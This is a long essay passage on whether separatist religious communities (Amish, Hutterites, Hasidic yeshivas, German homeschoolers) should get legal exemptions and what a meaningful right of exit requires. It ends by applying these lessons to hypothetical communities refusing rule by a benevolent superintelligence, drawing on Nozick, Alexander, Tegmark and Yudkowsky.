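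Fagan gives an example from Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani wives in the Netherlands, some of them abused by their husbands. Dutch law lets them divorce like anyone else. But they have grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that marriage makes her a mature woman. If she goes back to her parents, she disgraces them. A woman may face no rule against leaving and still feel that she would have to become somebody else to do it. Fagan distinguishes this from both a prohibition and a threat of banishment.

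Fagan grants that people do leave, so culture cannot make leaving impossible for everyone. He claims only that some people are much less able to leave than others, so giving everyone the same legal right does not protect them equally. This is hard to deny, but a court could hardly use it, because the court would face the same problem as with Frieda Yoder's testimony.

Okin's argument fits the Amish only in part. Amish girls get the same eight grades as Amish boys, and in the Geauga settlement daughters left about as often as sons. If an Amish upbringing made it much harder for girls than for boys to imagine leaving, one would expect a larger difference. Leaving may become harder for a woman after marriage, though, when she has small children and a husband who wants to stay.

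In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's wish to protect freedom of conscience but think he defines the freedom to leave too narrowly. They believe people need capabilities they can use as well as a right not to be coerced.

### Barry on the costs of leaving

Leaving a community always involves some loss, so someone has to decide which losses count against the community. The most useful answer is in the political philosopher Brian Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001), which sorts these losses by what a state could properly do about them.

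Barry called some costs of leaving intrinsic. A believer whose church expels her loses its sacraments, and no government can give them back. Associative costs come from other people doing what they have a right to do, as when her old friends stop visiting her. External costs are losses that nobody has a right to impose, such as losing her job because her employer disapproves of her change of religion. Barry thought the state should forbid these or compensate for them.

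An Amish woman who leaves after baptism can no longer take communion with her congregation, which is an intrinsic cost. Her sister will not eat at the same table, which is an associative one. If the Amish owner of a furniture shop sacks her for leaving, the cost is external and she should have a remedy.

An organised boycott is harder to classify, because each neighbour is free to trade elsewhere, but a whole district that stops trading with a man may ruin him. Andrew Yoder, an Amish farmer in Wayne County, Ohio, left his congregation for one that allowed cars because his sick daughter needed regular trips to the doctor. His old church shunned him, so he sued its leaders, and in 1947 a jury awarded him $5,000. American courts have since mostly treated shunning as protected religious practice. In 1987, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a former Jehovah's Witness whose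 friends had cut her off.

A legislature can use Barry's scheme to identify which burdens of leaving it could reduce, but the scheme doesn't address the heaviest one, the family's grief. A nineteen-year-old girl may care less about losing her job at the market than about making her mother cry, and no decent state would try to forbid her mother from crying.

### How free a young Amish woman is to go

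Taken together, these criticisms suggest that someone has a real right of exit only if:

1. she knows roughly what other lives are like;
2. she can do something that people outside will pay for;
3. she has enough money to live on until they do;
4. she has somewhere to go;
5. nobody will punish her for going.

The Amish do better on the first of these than many people would expect, because of Rumspringa. The word means "running around", and Amish America's *Rumspringa & Amish Youth (Myths & Realities)* describes it as the period of adolescence that begins at sixteen. The political scientist Steven Mazie used it as his test case in *Consenting Adults* (2005). He writes that the church releases young people from its rules for a year or more, and that they can try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock music before they decide whether to be baptised.

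Many young Amish people spend this period living at home, going to Sunday evening singings and looking for someone to marry, although books and films dwell on the wild parties. Even the parties give an unrepresentative view of the outside world. A boy who gets drunk in a field with thirty other Amish boys does not learn what a nurse or an electrical engineer does all day.

Rumspringa also comes at an unfortunate time. It starts at sixteen, the age at which Wisconsin would have let an Amish teenager leave school anyway. By the time he is free to explore the outside world, he has been out of school for two years and has stopped preparing for most of what he might find there.

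The exemption does the most damage to the skills people need if they leave. A young man on a construction crew has a trade he can use outside the community, but his sister may have spent the years since eighth grade cooking, sewing and minding younger children, work that pays badly outside, if it pays at all. Okin's worry therefore still applies even though boys and girls have had equal schooling, because the training that Burger accepted in place of high school is worth more outside to the boys. A diploma would help both siblings, though it would probably help the sister more.

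In many Amish families, children give most of their wages to their parents until they are about twenty-one, so someone who leaves at eighteen may have little saved. Older people who leave keep any farm or business they own, because the Amish hold property privately, but those who opted out of Social Security will have no pension from it.

Most people who leave the Amish have somewhere to go, often a nearby Mennonite church or an older brother or sister who left first. They also speak English, whereas a Hindustani wife newly arrived in the Netherlands might not have spoken Dutch.

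The Amish shun only those who leave after baptism. This is a better rule than one that treats every child born into a faith as bound to it. But the Amish church marries only baptised members, so a twenty-year-old woman who wants to marry has a strong reason to be baptised before she has settled her doubts. If the doubts return when she is thirty, with five children and a husband who believes, leaving would mean shunning and perhaps the end of her family life. The freedom to leave is greatest for a few years around the age of eighteen and shrinks quickly after that.

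Mazie argues that those who would tolerate illiberal groups greatly underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires, while those who would promote autonomy do not see how much interference it would take to provide one. He therefore doubts that exit should be the test of whether a liberal state accommodates a group. His point about interference seems right if leaving must be easy. To remove all five obstacles, a state would have to pay teenagers to leave and stop their parents from grieving. But a state can still judge a group by how free its members are to leave, and doing so shows what the state might improve. Evening classes and a small grant, for example, would involve very little interference.

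### Hofer v. Hofer

An Amish farmer who leaves his church can sell his farm, but a Hutterite who leaves has none to sell. Hutterites are also Anabaptists, but they live in colonies and hold their goods in common. According to an opinion published by the South Dakota Unified Judicial System, one colony owns all the land and all personal property, and everyone works solely for its benefit.

*Hofer v. Hofer*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1970, began at the Interlake Colony in Manitoba. The colony expelled several members who had taken up the teachings of the Radio Church of God. They asked for a share of the property they had spent years helping to build up. The colony answered that its articles of association gave individuals no share, and that anyone who stopped belonging to the Hutterite church lost the right to live there.

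The colony won. Justice Ritchie, writing for the majority, held that the Hutterites' religion could not be separated from their farming and common ownership, so the colony was not an ordinary business whose partners could demand a share of its property. The expelled men had accepted the articles. Chief Justice Cartwright added that someone who agrees to give up a claim to property if he leaves a church has not lost his religious freedom.

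Justice Pigeon dissented. He thought freedom of religion had to include the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church could not make rules that took that freedom away. He reasoned that it was nearly impossible for a Hutterite to reject the church's teachings when doing so meant losing everything he had.

Kukathas's standard would probably support the majority, because nobody physically prevented the men from leaving and they could move elsewhere in the country. Barry's categories favour Pigeon. The men had to lose their place at worship, and perhaps their friends, but they lost all their property because of a rule that the courts enforced. A colony needs judges to enforce its claim if it wants to keep a former member's share or evict him from his house, so whichever way the judges ruled, they helped determine what the men lost by leaving.

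The majority's best point was that the men had agreed, but they did so as young adults who had grown up on a colony, owned nothing and had little idea how else to live. The law does not hold people to every promise, even one made freely. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* gives the examples of bankruptcy and divorce in reply to the philosopher Michael Otsuka's argument that people might voluntarily bind themselves for life to a community's terms. Bankruptcy lets people escape debts they willingly took on, because a lifetime of hopeless debt is too much for any contract to impose, and one could say the same about a lifetime of unpaid work.

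Dividing up the colony would have been unfair to those who stayed, though. Suppose a colony has fifty adult members and property worth $10 million. An equal share is $200,000, so if ten people left, the colony would owe them $2 million and might have to sell a fifth of its land. The remaining forty could lose the life they chose because others stopped believing in it. A resettlement payment of $25,000 each would cost $250,000, which a colony of that size could borrow. It would give each person who left a deposit on a flat and some months to find work. A legislature could require such a payment, though the judges could not easily have invented one.

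Later rulings protect people who leave mainly by requiring fair procedure. In *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), another colony asked the courts to remove Daniel Hofer senior and his supporters. The Supreme Court of Canada explained that Hutterites punish offenders by shunning them and regard anyone who refuses the punishment as having removed himself from the church, so in their view hardly anyone is ever expelled. Hofer won because the colony had not given him fair notice, but a colony that gives proper notice can still send a man away with nothing. The same court later held that five people expelled from an Ethiopian Orthodox congregation in Toronto had no legal recourse (iNFOnews, *Members of Ontario church cannot sue over expulsions from congregation*).

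A federal court in South Dakota refused to hear a property dispute between a Hutterite colony and its members. According to Church Law & Tax (1995), the judge reasoned that the church governs a Hutterite's life "essentially from cradle to grave", so any ruling would entangle the court in doctrine. Under this reasoning, the more completely a church controls its members' lives, the less help they would get from the court, even though they would need more outside help to leave.

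### Children who cannot leave

The Interlake men were adults, but a girl of six cannot leave an Amish farm at all, and if a girl of fourteen runs away, the police will usually bring her home. Hardly anyone objects to this, because small children need someone in charge of them. But for most of her childhood, a girl has no right to leave the community that has authority over her, and in those years the community also decides what she will know when she gains that right.

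In *Culture Constrains*, the legal scholar Janet Halley argues that a group that wants to survive has to raise children in its culture, and that this upbringing shapes them. Every family does this, so it is not in itself an objection to the Amish. But a defender of the Amish cannot justify how the community raises a child merely by saying that she may leave later, because her upbringing affects whether she can.

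Kukathas could reply that he promised only that nobody would stop a person from leaving, not that she would be able to leave. But the right of exit would then no longer explain why the community's authority over the child is acceptable. He would have to rely on his distrust of the state. That is a serious argument, but it is about whether the state or the community would do more harm, and the answer depends partly on what the state wants to require. A state that takes children from their parents, for example, is far more dangerous than one that requires an arithmetic test.

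*The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* suggests that teachers should make sure pupils have a reasonable ability to leave their community if membership becomes too painful, rather than try to turn them into rational choosers of their beliefs. This aim is more modest than Gutmann's or Callan's. It is close to the idea of holding a child's right in trust, but it does not require her to keep every career open.

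Evening classes and a grant can wait until an Amish girl is twenty, but they are no use to her if she has never heard of them or believes that she has no choice about baptism. Before the end of eighth grade, an Amish teacher could explain that the law lets her leave at eighteen, how to get identity papers, where adults go to finish school, and what a few ordinary jobs involve. Her parents might well dislike these lessons more than they would dislike algebra, because she would be learning how to leave.

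## Whether other separatist communities are owed the same exemption

Amish schools teach reading in English, so an Amish girl who heard such a lesson could at least look things up afterwards. Yochonon Lowen, who went to school among the Tash Hasidim of Boisbriand, near Montreal, could not have done so. His wife testified that he could read neither English nor French when he graduated at eighteen, according to The Forward's *Quebec court rejects ex-Hasidic couple's suit over lack of secular education*.

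Hasidim are ultra-Orthodox Jews who follow hereditary rabbinic leaders, mostly speak Yiddish at home and, like the Amish, keep apart from wider society on principle. Many of their boys' schools, or yeshivas, spend most of the day on Jewish law and scripture. A state that excuses the Amish from part of its school law needs a reason for refusing the Hasidim. *Yoder* provides an awkward one, because Burger relied on the Amish's good record and doubted that many other groups could match it.

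### Rewarding a religion and predicting harm

If an exemption is a reward for good conduct, the state is grading religions, and a believer's freedom depends on how hard her neighbours work. But a court can also treat a group's record as evidence, much as an insurer charges careful drivers less because it expects fewer claims from them, not because it admires their character. A court can ask whether earlier exemptions left people destitute, whether the group is the Amish, Hasidim or a commune of atheists who admire Thoreau. The record then counts only so far as it bears on the purpose of the law. For example, the low rate of burglary among the Amish does not show whether a girl who leaves them could pass a nursing course.

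Even this approach favours established groups, since a new sect has no record to show. Burger simply excluded such groups, but a legislature could grant them an exemption for a few years and renew it if their children do well enough on tests.

In 1989 New York's legislature drew a public school district around Kiryas Joel, a village of Satmar Hasidim, so that disabled children there could get special education without going to school among outsiders. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in 1994. Justice Souter objected that nothing guaranteed the same treatment to the next religious group that needed it.

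### New York's substantial equivalence rule

For more than 130 years, New York has required private schools to give an education "substantially equivalent" to that of public schools. According to JNS's *NYC must say publicly how it decides if yeshivahs are complying*, the law is widely seen as having anti-Catholic origins, so suspicion of religious bias is not new. A school may teach as much religion as it likes if it also teaches subjects such as English, mathematics, science and social studies well enough.

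Officials paid little attention to Hasidic schools until 2015, when the advocacy group Young Advocates for Fair Education complained that many yeshiva students were entering adulthood without basic skills. In 2018 the legislature told the state Education Department to judge schools like yeshivas itself. Opponents challenged that law as a breach of the separation of church and state, according to NYCLU's *New State Equivalency Guidelines for Nonpublic Schools Fall Short*.

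In September 2022 the Board of Regents, which oversees education in the state, ordered local authorities to decide on every private school by the end of June 2025. New York Focus' *New York’s Ultra-Orthodox Yeshivas Challenge New State Education Mandates* (2025) says that a *New York Times* investigation partly prompted the new rules. The investigation documented widespread failures in basic secular subjects at Hasidic yeshivas, according to The Forward's *New York set to strengthen oversight of secular studies at Orthodox schools*.

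In 2023 an eight-year official investigation found that 18 of the 27 Hasidic schools it studied were not teaching enough English, mathematics, science and social studies.

The Jewish Press (2026), a newspaper that has long challenged how officials judge yeshivas, obtained results from the Regents examinations, the state's high-school tests. Yeshivas had 19 of the top 20 private-school scores in English. Several in Brooklyn averaged in the high 80s and 90s, compared with 58.4 for public schools. The newspaper concedes that yeshivas that give these tests may not represent the rest. A school that hardly teaches English has little reason to enter its pupils for an English examination, so the schools that failed the investigation are probably missing from these results.

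Both findings can be true, since "yeshiva" covers very different schools. They also suggest that the state can judge schools without judging Judaism, because Orthodox Jewish schools are among both the best and the worst.

### Enforcement, and the retreat from it

Most of the failing schools agreed to work with the state. Two in Williamsburg, Brooklyn, with more than 1,000 pupils between them, did not, according to Ynet's *New York pulls funding from Hasidic yeshivas over education standards*. In February 2025 the state told them that they no longer counted as schools for compulsory education. JTA's *2 NYC yeshivas are not meeting standards and must effectively close* (2025) called it the first time the state had effectively closed a Hasidic school. Agudath Israel's *NY Court Citing New Legislation Stays Yeshiva Shutdowns* reproduces a letter telling parents that "your child will no longer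 be able to attend this school". Three more yeshivas lost their status and funding later that year.

Four Hasidic academies in Brooklyn had already complained to the federal Department of Education that New York was discriminating against them, but they and their allies got more from the state legislature. In May 2025, the legislature changed the equivalence rule through the state budget, although the state Education Department campaigned against the change (Barclay and Schwartzott, 2025, *Substantial Equivalency Law for Nonpublic Schools Amended*). The new law gives yeshivas more than seven extra years to comply and lets schools design exams and choose their own accreditors.

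A month later, New York's highest court decided *Matter of Parents for Educ. & Religious Liberty in Schs. v. Young* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court Strikes Balance on Secular Standards, Religious Schools* (2025), the court ruled unanimously that the state may declare that a yeshiva falls short, but may not close it or force its pupils out. Parents must then work out for themselves how to comply with the law. A trial judge in Albany later ruled on the yeshivas that had already failed. According to Yeshiva World News' *LEGAL SHOWDOWN*, which sympathises with the yeshivas, the judge ordered that they "immediately satisfy" the rule once they choose one of the new forms of assessment, so on that reading a school complies before any pupil is tested.

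Michael Rebell, a Columbia University professor, has brought a lawsuit to overturn the 2025 law. The plaintiffs are children, suing through their parents and on behalf of others in their position, so children have the formal part in the dispute that Douglas found lacking in *Yoder*. *Proposed Brief of Parents for Educational And Religious Liberty in Schools* (2026), which that group and Torah Umesorah filed in February, asks the court to dismiss the case. Both groups defend yeshivas. On 12 November 2026 an appeals court separately ordered New York City to give The Jewish Press its internal records on how it interprets the equivalence rule, including documents on what *Yoder* means for the yeshivas.

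### Whether Yoder covers the yeshivas

Hasidim easily meet some of Burger's conditions. Their religion is old, their way of life is inseparable from it, and nobody doubts their sincerity. They also keep boys in school well past fourteen. But the yeshivas that failed were cutting back, from early childhood, the basic subjects that the Amish accept. Justice White's vote for the Amish fathers depended on their accepting such subjects.

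The loss is also harder to repair. Ruth, the Amish eighteen-year-old, would need perhaps a year or two to catch up on high-school work. A man of eighteen who cannot read English cannot fill in the application for the course, and he has to learn to read English before he can start the same work.

Hasidim are owed the same test as the Amish, though the results may differ. The state could ask whether children in any exempt school can read, write and do arithmetic in the country's language by about age fourteen. Amish schools would probably pass, judging by the old test scores John Hostetler reported. Some yeshivas would pass easily and others would fail. A yeshiva could still spend most of its day on the Talmud, the compilation of Jewish law and argument, because the state would check results rather than hours.

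A supporter of the yeshivas can object that this only looks neutral, because years of arguing over difficult legal texts train the mind in ways an English test doesn't measure. That's true, and a fair state should not call a boy with that training uneducated. But an employer or a college will still expect him to read English. The 2025 law concedes too much to this objection, because a school that designs its own test can leave out whatever it doesn't teach.

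### What limited secular schooling does to earnings

The Forward's *Three more New York City yeshivas lose status and funding* reports that defenders say yeshiva graduates outperform public-school graduates in many ways, while critics say the lack of secular teaching leaves adults dependent on others. American surveys do little to settle this question, as was also the case with Amish incomes.

Israel has better data, since ultra-Orthodox Jews make up more than a tenth of its population and its statisticians follow them closely. Many ultra-Orthodox boys stop studying mathematics and English at about thirteen. Around half of ultra-Orthodox men have jobs, compared with well over four-fifths of other Jewish men, and those who work earn much less on average.

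Missing lessons do not explain the whole gap. Many of these men study religious texts full-time as adults instead of looking for work. For decades this also let them defer military service, but the economist Eli Berman observed in 2000 that they typically kept studying long after they no longer faced the draft. He argued that years of study prove a man's commitment to a community whose members support one another, and that public subsidies encourage him to sacrifice more. If Berman is right, teaching every boy algebra would raise employment by less than the raw comparison suggests.

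Ultra-Orthodox girls' schools teach more secular subjects than the boys' schools do, and ultra-Orthodox women work at close to the rate of other Jewish women. That fits the view that secular schooling improves employment, but the community also expects women to earn while their husbands study. A better test would compare ultra-Orthodox men with and without secular schooling who have left full-time study and want jobs.

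In 2008 Israel's parliament allowed secondary yeshivas to receive state money without teaching the core secular subjects, and the High Court let the law stand in 2014. A mistaken exemption affects outsiders more when the exempt group is larger. Only about one American in 800 is Amish, so the rest of the country would barely notice if every Amish exemption were a mistake, whereas a similar mistake in Israel would affect everyone's taxes.

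### The Lowen and Wasserstein suit

Lowen and his wife, Clara Wasserstein, left their community in 2010 and later took Quebec to court. They said they had received almost no secular education in the Tash schools of the 1980s and early 1990s. CKPG Today's *Ex-Hasidic couple lose case against Quebec government over inadequate education* (2020) reports that Lowen testified he had never heard of science. Their lawyers explain in Trudel Johnston & Lespérance's *Illegal hasidic schools* that, instead of money, the couple sought a declaration that the schools were operating illegally and that the government was failing in its duty to the children still in them.

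Justice Martin Castonguay dismissed the case in December 2020, though he acknowledged past problems. According to Bucher (2020), he reasoned that a declaration is meant for "real and current" problems, and that Quebec had passed laws in 2017 that let it act when a child receives an inadequate education. Hasidic parents also register their children as homeschooled so that school boards can make sure they get more secular teaching, and the judge thought this scheme had been a success. The Forward notes that the press account of the ruling did not explain how he measured this. The couple did not appeal.

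The outcome shows how hard it is to enforce a right in trust. A boy of ten in such a school will not sue, and he may not know that other children study science. By the time he is old enough to object, the government can say it has changed its policy. Lowen and Wasserstein might have avoided this problem by claiming damages for their own lost schooling, since a later reform does not undo a past injury. But they would have had to explain why they waited so long.

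### Unregistered schools in England

English law has a standard much like Feinberg's. In a 1985 case about an ultra-Orthodox school in London, Mr Justice Woolf held that an education may be suitable if it mainly equips a child for life in his own community, as long as it does not prevent him from choosing another way of life later.

Enforcement in England has been weaker than the principle, and some yeshivas have escaped inspection because they teach so little. Anyone who runs a school giving full-time education to five or more children of compulsory school age must register it, and running an unregistered one is a crime. But officials have held that a place teaching only religious texts does not offer a broad enough education to count as a school. In December 2024 ministers introduced the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to close this gap by extending registration to full-time institutions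 whatever they teach. Parents may still educate their children at home.

### Photographs of Hutterites

In *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada considered an exemption that did not reduce any child's schooling. The colony's Hutterites, who live communally like those in *Hofer*, believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to be photographed willingly. From 1974 Alberta gave religious objectors driving licences without photographs. It ended the practice in 2003 because it was building a facial recognition database to stop people from holding licences under false names. About 450 people had licences without photographs, about 250 of them Hutterites.

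Alberta offered to leave the photograph off the licence or to seal it in an envelope, but insisted on keeping a copy in the database. The colony offered to accept licences stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes". Neither side could accept the other's proposal. Two Alberta courts ruled for the colony, and the province appealed.

Canadian courts let a government limit a right if it can justify the limit under the *Oakes* test, which has four parts:

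1. The law must have a pressing and substantial goal.
2. The limit on the right must be rationally connected to that goal.
3. It must impair the right as little as reasonably possible.
4. The good it does must be in proportion to the harm.

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for four of the seven judges, held that Alberta met all of them. At the third step, a court considers only alternatives that would still substantially achieve the government's goal. She reasoned that the stamped licence would not, because a criminal could take over a Hutterite's identity and the software would have no photograph with which to detect him. The fourth step therefore decided the case. She thought the colony could hire drivers, which would cost money and make it less self-sufficient but would leave its members a meaningful choice about their religion.

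Justice Rosalie Abella, dissenting, noted that the old licences had been in use for 29 years and that Alberta had no evidence they had caused any harm. More than 700,000 Albertans had no driving licence, so their faces were missing from the database too. She thought 250 more would make hardly any difference, while making Hutterites rely on outsiders for transport would damage the independence on which their religious life depends. McLachlin answered that Alberta's aim was to protect its licensing system, and that it could do so without first stopping every kind of identity theft. Justice Louis LeBel, also dissenting, would not treat the government's goal as fixed and thought a somewhat less secure system might strike a fair balance. Justice Morris Fish agreed with both dissents.

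Abella has the stronger argument on the numbers, but McLachlin's approach explains the result. She wrote that "the court's ultimate perspective is societal", and so asked whether the law was justified for Canada as a whole. A few hundred objectors will seldom win on that question. In *Mast*, the American dispute over Amish dishwater, the state instead had to justify refusing an exception to particular families.

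The difference in evidence may also have mattered. Alberta conceded that it was limiting religious freedom, so the colony apparently relied on a single affidavit to show the effect on its life, according to ABlawg (2009). McLachlin noted that the affidavit did not explain why the colony could not hire drivers. The fathers in *Yoder* had called a range of experts on Amish life. Ginn (2015), in *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony*, still thinks the majority arguably played down the harm.

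Abella also quoted historians who wrote that Hutterites look after their old people, never become a public charge and apparently commit no serious crimes. The first two points help to show how much self-sufficiency matters to Hutterites, but their honesty has little to do with the risk of fraud. Alberta was worried about outsiders who might impersonate a Hutterite, and an honest person's identity is as easy to steal as anyone else's.

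The old exemption had also treated believers unequally. Alberta had refused it to a man who followed native spirituality, because he belonged to no recognised organisation that shared his beliefs. The 2003 rule ended that inequality by refusing everyone. The Hutterites also claimed religious discrimination, but McLachlin briefly dismissed the claim, calling the rule a neutral policy choice. Equal treatment alone therefore does little for a minority, since a government can provide it by abolishing the exemption.

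### Home education in Germany

Fritz and Marianna Konrad, members of a Bible-centred Christian community in south-west Germany, taught their two children at home with materials and supervision from an institution for devout parents. They objected to sex education, violence among pupils and fairy tales about witches and dwarfs. The German courts refused to excuse the children from primary school, and in *Konrad v. Germany* (2006) the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the family's complaint.

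In the Konrad case, the German judges held that children must meet classmates from every background, and that society has an interest in preventing "parallel societies" built on separate convictions. They did not claim that the Konrad children were learning too little. They thought that minorities should not shut themselves out, just as others should not exclude them. The European judges accepted this reasoning. They read the European Convention as putting the child's right to education before the parents' convictions, and as leaving each country free to decide whether to allow home education, since European countries disagree about it. The parents could still teach their religion after school and at weekends.

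In *Yoder*, Burger thought that the long separation of the Amish from the world strengthened their claim. The German courts took almost the opposite view, regarding separation as the harm that school attendance is meant to prevent. A separatist community could not easily win under that rule, even if its children could read well.

The Konrads also complained that officials excused other children, such as those whose parents travelled for work. The European judges replied that those exemptions were merely practical. That reply was too hasty, because a child whose parents work at travelling fairs misses the same contact with classmates as Rebekka Konrad did, and a parent may find it harder to act against conscience than to change jobs. Since *Fulton*, an American judge would at least have to ask whether excusing each group threatens the law's purpose equally.

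Germany enforced the rule much more harshly against Dirk and Petra Wunderlich, who paid fines for years and kept their four children at home. A family court transferred part of their parental authority to the youth office in 2012. Officials tried several times to test what the children knew, but the family refused. On 29 August 2013 police helped to carry the children out of the house one by one. The children spent three weeks in a children's home and returned to their parents after they had been tested and the parents had agreed to send them to school. The parents withdrew them again the following June.

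A German appeal court then restored the parents' right to decide where the children lived. It found that the children's level of knowledge was "not alarming", that nobody was keeping them from school against their will, and that removing them permanently would hurt them more than home education would. Even so, in *Case of Wunderlich v. Germany* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the family's rights. It judged the authorities by what they knew in 2013, when they feared that the father might harm the children, and it blamed the parents for preventing the tests. Monk (2019) points out in *Wunderlich v. Germany* that the case was about how Germany had enforced compulsory schooling and not directly about the policy itself.

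The case is good evidence for Kukathas's fear of the state. The officials reasonably wanted to know whether the children were learning, but they found out by frightening four children who turned out to be doing acceptably. A country that allowed home education in return for a yearly test could have found this out with much less force if the parents cooperated. The Wunderlichs might have refused the test too, since they objected to any schooling outside the family and the father called children the "property" of their parents.

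### What predicts the result

| Dispute | What the community wanted | Who bore the cost | Schooling lost | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yoder* (1972) | To end school after eighth grade | The children, especially those who leave | Up to two years | The parents |
| New York yeshivas (2025) | Freedom from state control of secular teaching | The pupils | Much of the secular curriculum in the failing schools | Mostly the yeshivas |
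| Lowen and Wasserstein (2020) | Nothing; former members wanted stricter enforcement | The pupils | Almost all secular teaching, by the couple's account | Quebec and the schools |
| *Wilson Colony* (2009) | Driving licences without photographs | The public, through a small risk of fraud | None | Alberta |
| *Konrad* (2006) | To teach at home | The children, in lost contact with classmates | Perhaps little, apart from school itself | Germany |
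| *Wunderlich* (2019) | To teach at home and keep full parental authority | The children, in the same way | Some, though the children's knowledge was "not alarming" | Germany |

These six well-known disputes are not a fair sample, so any pattern is tentative. But the amount of schooling lost clearly does not predict who wins. The Hutterites lost even though their claim took no child out of lessons, while the yeshivas kept most of their freedom even though some of them taught very little English. Good conduct does not predict the outcome either, since the Hutterites have much the same reputation as the Amish. Harm to outsiders helps to explain why the Amish lost over vaccines in *Miller*, but it does not explain the Hutterites' loss well, because the risk in Alberta was tiny.

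The burden of proof explains the different outcomes better. The Amish won because Wisconsin had to show that two years of school mattered for their children, and could not. But McLachlin allowed Alberta to rely on reasonable predictions about fraud, and the European judges gave Germany wide discretion over its schools. The outcome also depends on what a country thinks its schools are for. A community can offer to teach skills itself, but it has no substitute to offer if schools exist to mix children together.

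Political strength also helps a community win an exemption. Hasidic voters are numerous and well organised, and the yeshivas owe much of their success to the New York legislature. The Amish in Kansas also got their exemption from legislators, after losing in court. A group that is small, new or disliked can expect less from politicians, and it will not persuade a judge who wants it to resemble the Amish.

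## What the cases imply for communities that refuse rule by a superintelligence

All of these communities dealt with governments run by people, whom voters could replace and judges could overrule. Suppose instead that most people have accepted a superintelligent ruler, an AI system far more capable than humans that holds final authority over their society. It cures their diseases, teaches their children and settles their disputes, and does so well and kindly. One community, which includes families with children, refuses its rule and wants to keep relying on human doctors, teachers and decisions.

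No superintelligence rules people today, and a benevolent one may be impossible to build. But several writers have considered how a very powerful authority might treat people who want to live differently, and they repeatedly encountered the problem of what to do about those people's children.

### Many communities under one light government

The philosopher Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world to live in, with whatever people they like, but everyone in it has the same power and may leave for a world of their own. If a man creates a world of servants, they will leave and he will soon be alone. A world lasts only if none of its members can think of a better one that would accept them.

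Real people cannot create worlds, so Nozick settled for a territory of voluntary communities. A central authority stops them from attacking one another and enforces each person's right to leave. A community may be as strict as its members will put up with, even though the central authority is libertarian.

Nozick's proposal is close to Kukathas's archipelago, but he worried more about ignorance. A real community might keep its members from learning about the alternatives so that they would not leave. He was most concerned about children, and he left that problem unsolved. Someone has to make sure they hear about other ways of living, but their parents may not want them to know that there is a sexually permissive community nearby.

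Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes in some detail how separate communities could each live by their own rules. A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group that wants to found a colony. Conservative Christians, strict libertarians and people who want to lose weight each get an island. A central government, UniGov, prevents wars and stops one island's pollution from harming another. It also lets each community decide how much contact it has with outside media, so nobody may send televisions to an island that has renounced them.

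Alexander then imagines that the Christians have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. At a minimum, he thinks, UniGov must let her walk into a nearby embassy and get a free ticket out. If anyone tries to stop her or threatens her family, "UniGov burns their city and salts their field." (That is presumably a joke, since the city would be full of other people's children.)

Alexander does not think a free ticket is enough. An abused child may be too young to know that she can escape, or may feel that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and every child must take a class from a UniGov representative, whatever else she learns. The class describes the other communities, gives a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and tells her where she can ask to leave. The first place on the list is always the capital, which takes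 anyone.

So a community can ban television, but it cannot keep out the teacher. Meaningness, an online book sympathetic to Alexander's idea, names universalism, the belief that the same meanings must hold for everyone everywhere, as the main ideological obstacle to that idea. Yet Alexander still needs one universal requirement, a class for every child, and it is the part of his idea that separatist parents are most likely to resent.

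One critic asked who would teach the class and write its curriculum, and complained that the islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. The essay does not really answer these objections. Anyone may think their own worldview is the one free of brainwashing. The choice of teacher and curriculum matters more if the teacher is a superintelligence, because an hour with a teacher more persuasive than any before it might convince everyone on an island to leave without telling them anything false.

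Alexander also doubts whether people would use a right to leave. Americans can move fairly easily to another state, and many say they would prefer Canada, but few move for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and houses. He concludes that his archipelago is not a practical plan, though he would like the world to become a bit more like it.

### Zones for people who want to stay human

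In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) notes that employees can leave most companies, that cults strongly discourage their members from leaving, and that North Koreans cannot leave their country. He expects superintelligence to change such hierarchies but does not claim to know whether they will become more or less authoritarian.

His book describes twelve possible futures, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes in a line or two each. In the "libertarian utopia", property rights let humans and superintelligent machines live in peace. Some people stay in human-only zones, which ban machines as clever as themselves. They are richer and healthier than people today, but they understand little of what goes on elsewhere. The weak point is that the machines would have to keep respecting property rights that the human owners could no longer defend.

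Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" is closer to the ruler supposed here. That AI divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including religious ones. A few rules apply everywhere, such as bans on harming people and on building a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds its own. Someone who breaks a local rule can choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. The AI gives children in every sector a basic education, which teaches them about humanity as a whole and their freedom to move. This provision for children is nearly the same as Alexander's.

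There is even a traditional sector, where people farm as their ancestors did but need not fear famine or disease. That would suit someone who likes farming, but not a community that objects to the ruler, because the ruler still keeps disease away.

Tegmark also describes a "protector god" that intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. A community could hardly refuse its rule, because it would not know what it was refusing. In another of his futures, a "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence. Holdouts could live under it fairly easily, since it offers them almost nothing to refuse.

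### How much agreement the ruler would need

Nozick, Alexander and Tegmark start from a map of communities, whereas Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, started from the wishes of everybody alive. He proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B.

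Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 percent. The system would need broad agreement before steering people towards one particular future, but much less agreement to keep them out of one. He suggested that it should be slow to say yes and should "listen carefully" for a no.

This looks promising for holdouts, who are few but feel strongly and mostly want the ruler not to do something. But there are three difficulties.

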